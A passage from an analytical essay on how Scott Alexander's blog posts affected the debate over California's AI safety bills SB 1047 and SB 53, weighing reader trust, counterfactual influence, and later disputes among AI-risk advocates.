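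Alexander's October post could have helped these critics. He opened it with a private pitch to a senator and joked that one of the three sponsors wasn't "part of our conspiracy", as if the other two were. A hostile writer could easily have quoted the joke as a confession. A year later, Kevin Frazier, a co-host of *Scaling Laws*, reminded Wiener that people had accused him of "cloak and dagger type sessions" and of listening to only one side. Wiener attributed the accusations to "conspiracy-brain" on X and said he had sent drafts to people who later became opponents.

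No opponent is known to have done so. The post came out after the veto, so it can't have hurt SB 1047. It also didn't stop SB 53 from becoming law. The connections that Ball attacked were real and mostly public, so he would have had the same material if Alexander had written nothing.

The post's tone put off some commenters. One wrote that its omissions had lowered their opinion of effective altruists in general. But another, who was glad the bill had failed, preferred Alexander's open partisanship to false objectivity. There was no obvious drop in readership. The 2025 survey, taken after the post, had only six fewer respondents than the one before, though this is a rough measure of trust because people can keep reading a blogger they trust less. If Alexander did lose some trust, it probably matters most with readers who disagree with him about AI, since they read him partly for his reputation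 for fairness.

### If Alexander had written nothing

SB 1047 would almost certainly have had the same history without the blog. Wiener published his outline eight months before Alexander's explainer, and the sponsors had their own experts and lobbyists. Newsom heard from major donors and fellow Democrats in Congress who wanted a veto, and a few more blog posts probably would not have outweighed them.

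Without the blog's coverage, fewer people would have read Mowshowitz's analysis, and some would have gone on believing, as Alexander had heard on Twitter, that the bill banned open-source AI. The bill's supporters might have had fewer volunteers and fewer arguments made in their favour online. Fewer people would also have picked up Alexander's mistaken account of how safe the bill required a model to be.

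Without the blog, the argument among people who fear AI would have been more noticeably different. Somebody else could have summarised the 2023 debate, but perhaps not for an audience of thousands outside the Effective Altruism Forum. The 2026 dispute over stopping unilaterally would probably have happened in some form, since employees of the AI companies were already calling for a slower pace. But without Alexander's attack, Buterin and others might not have explained their reasons in such detail.

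The grants he recommended for monitoring technology might eventually matter more than anything he wrote about SB 1047, but only if governments agree to a pause, which they haven't done so far.
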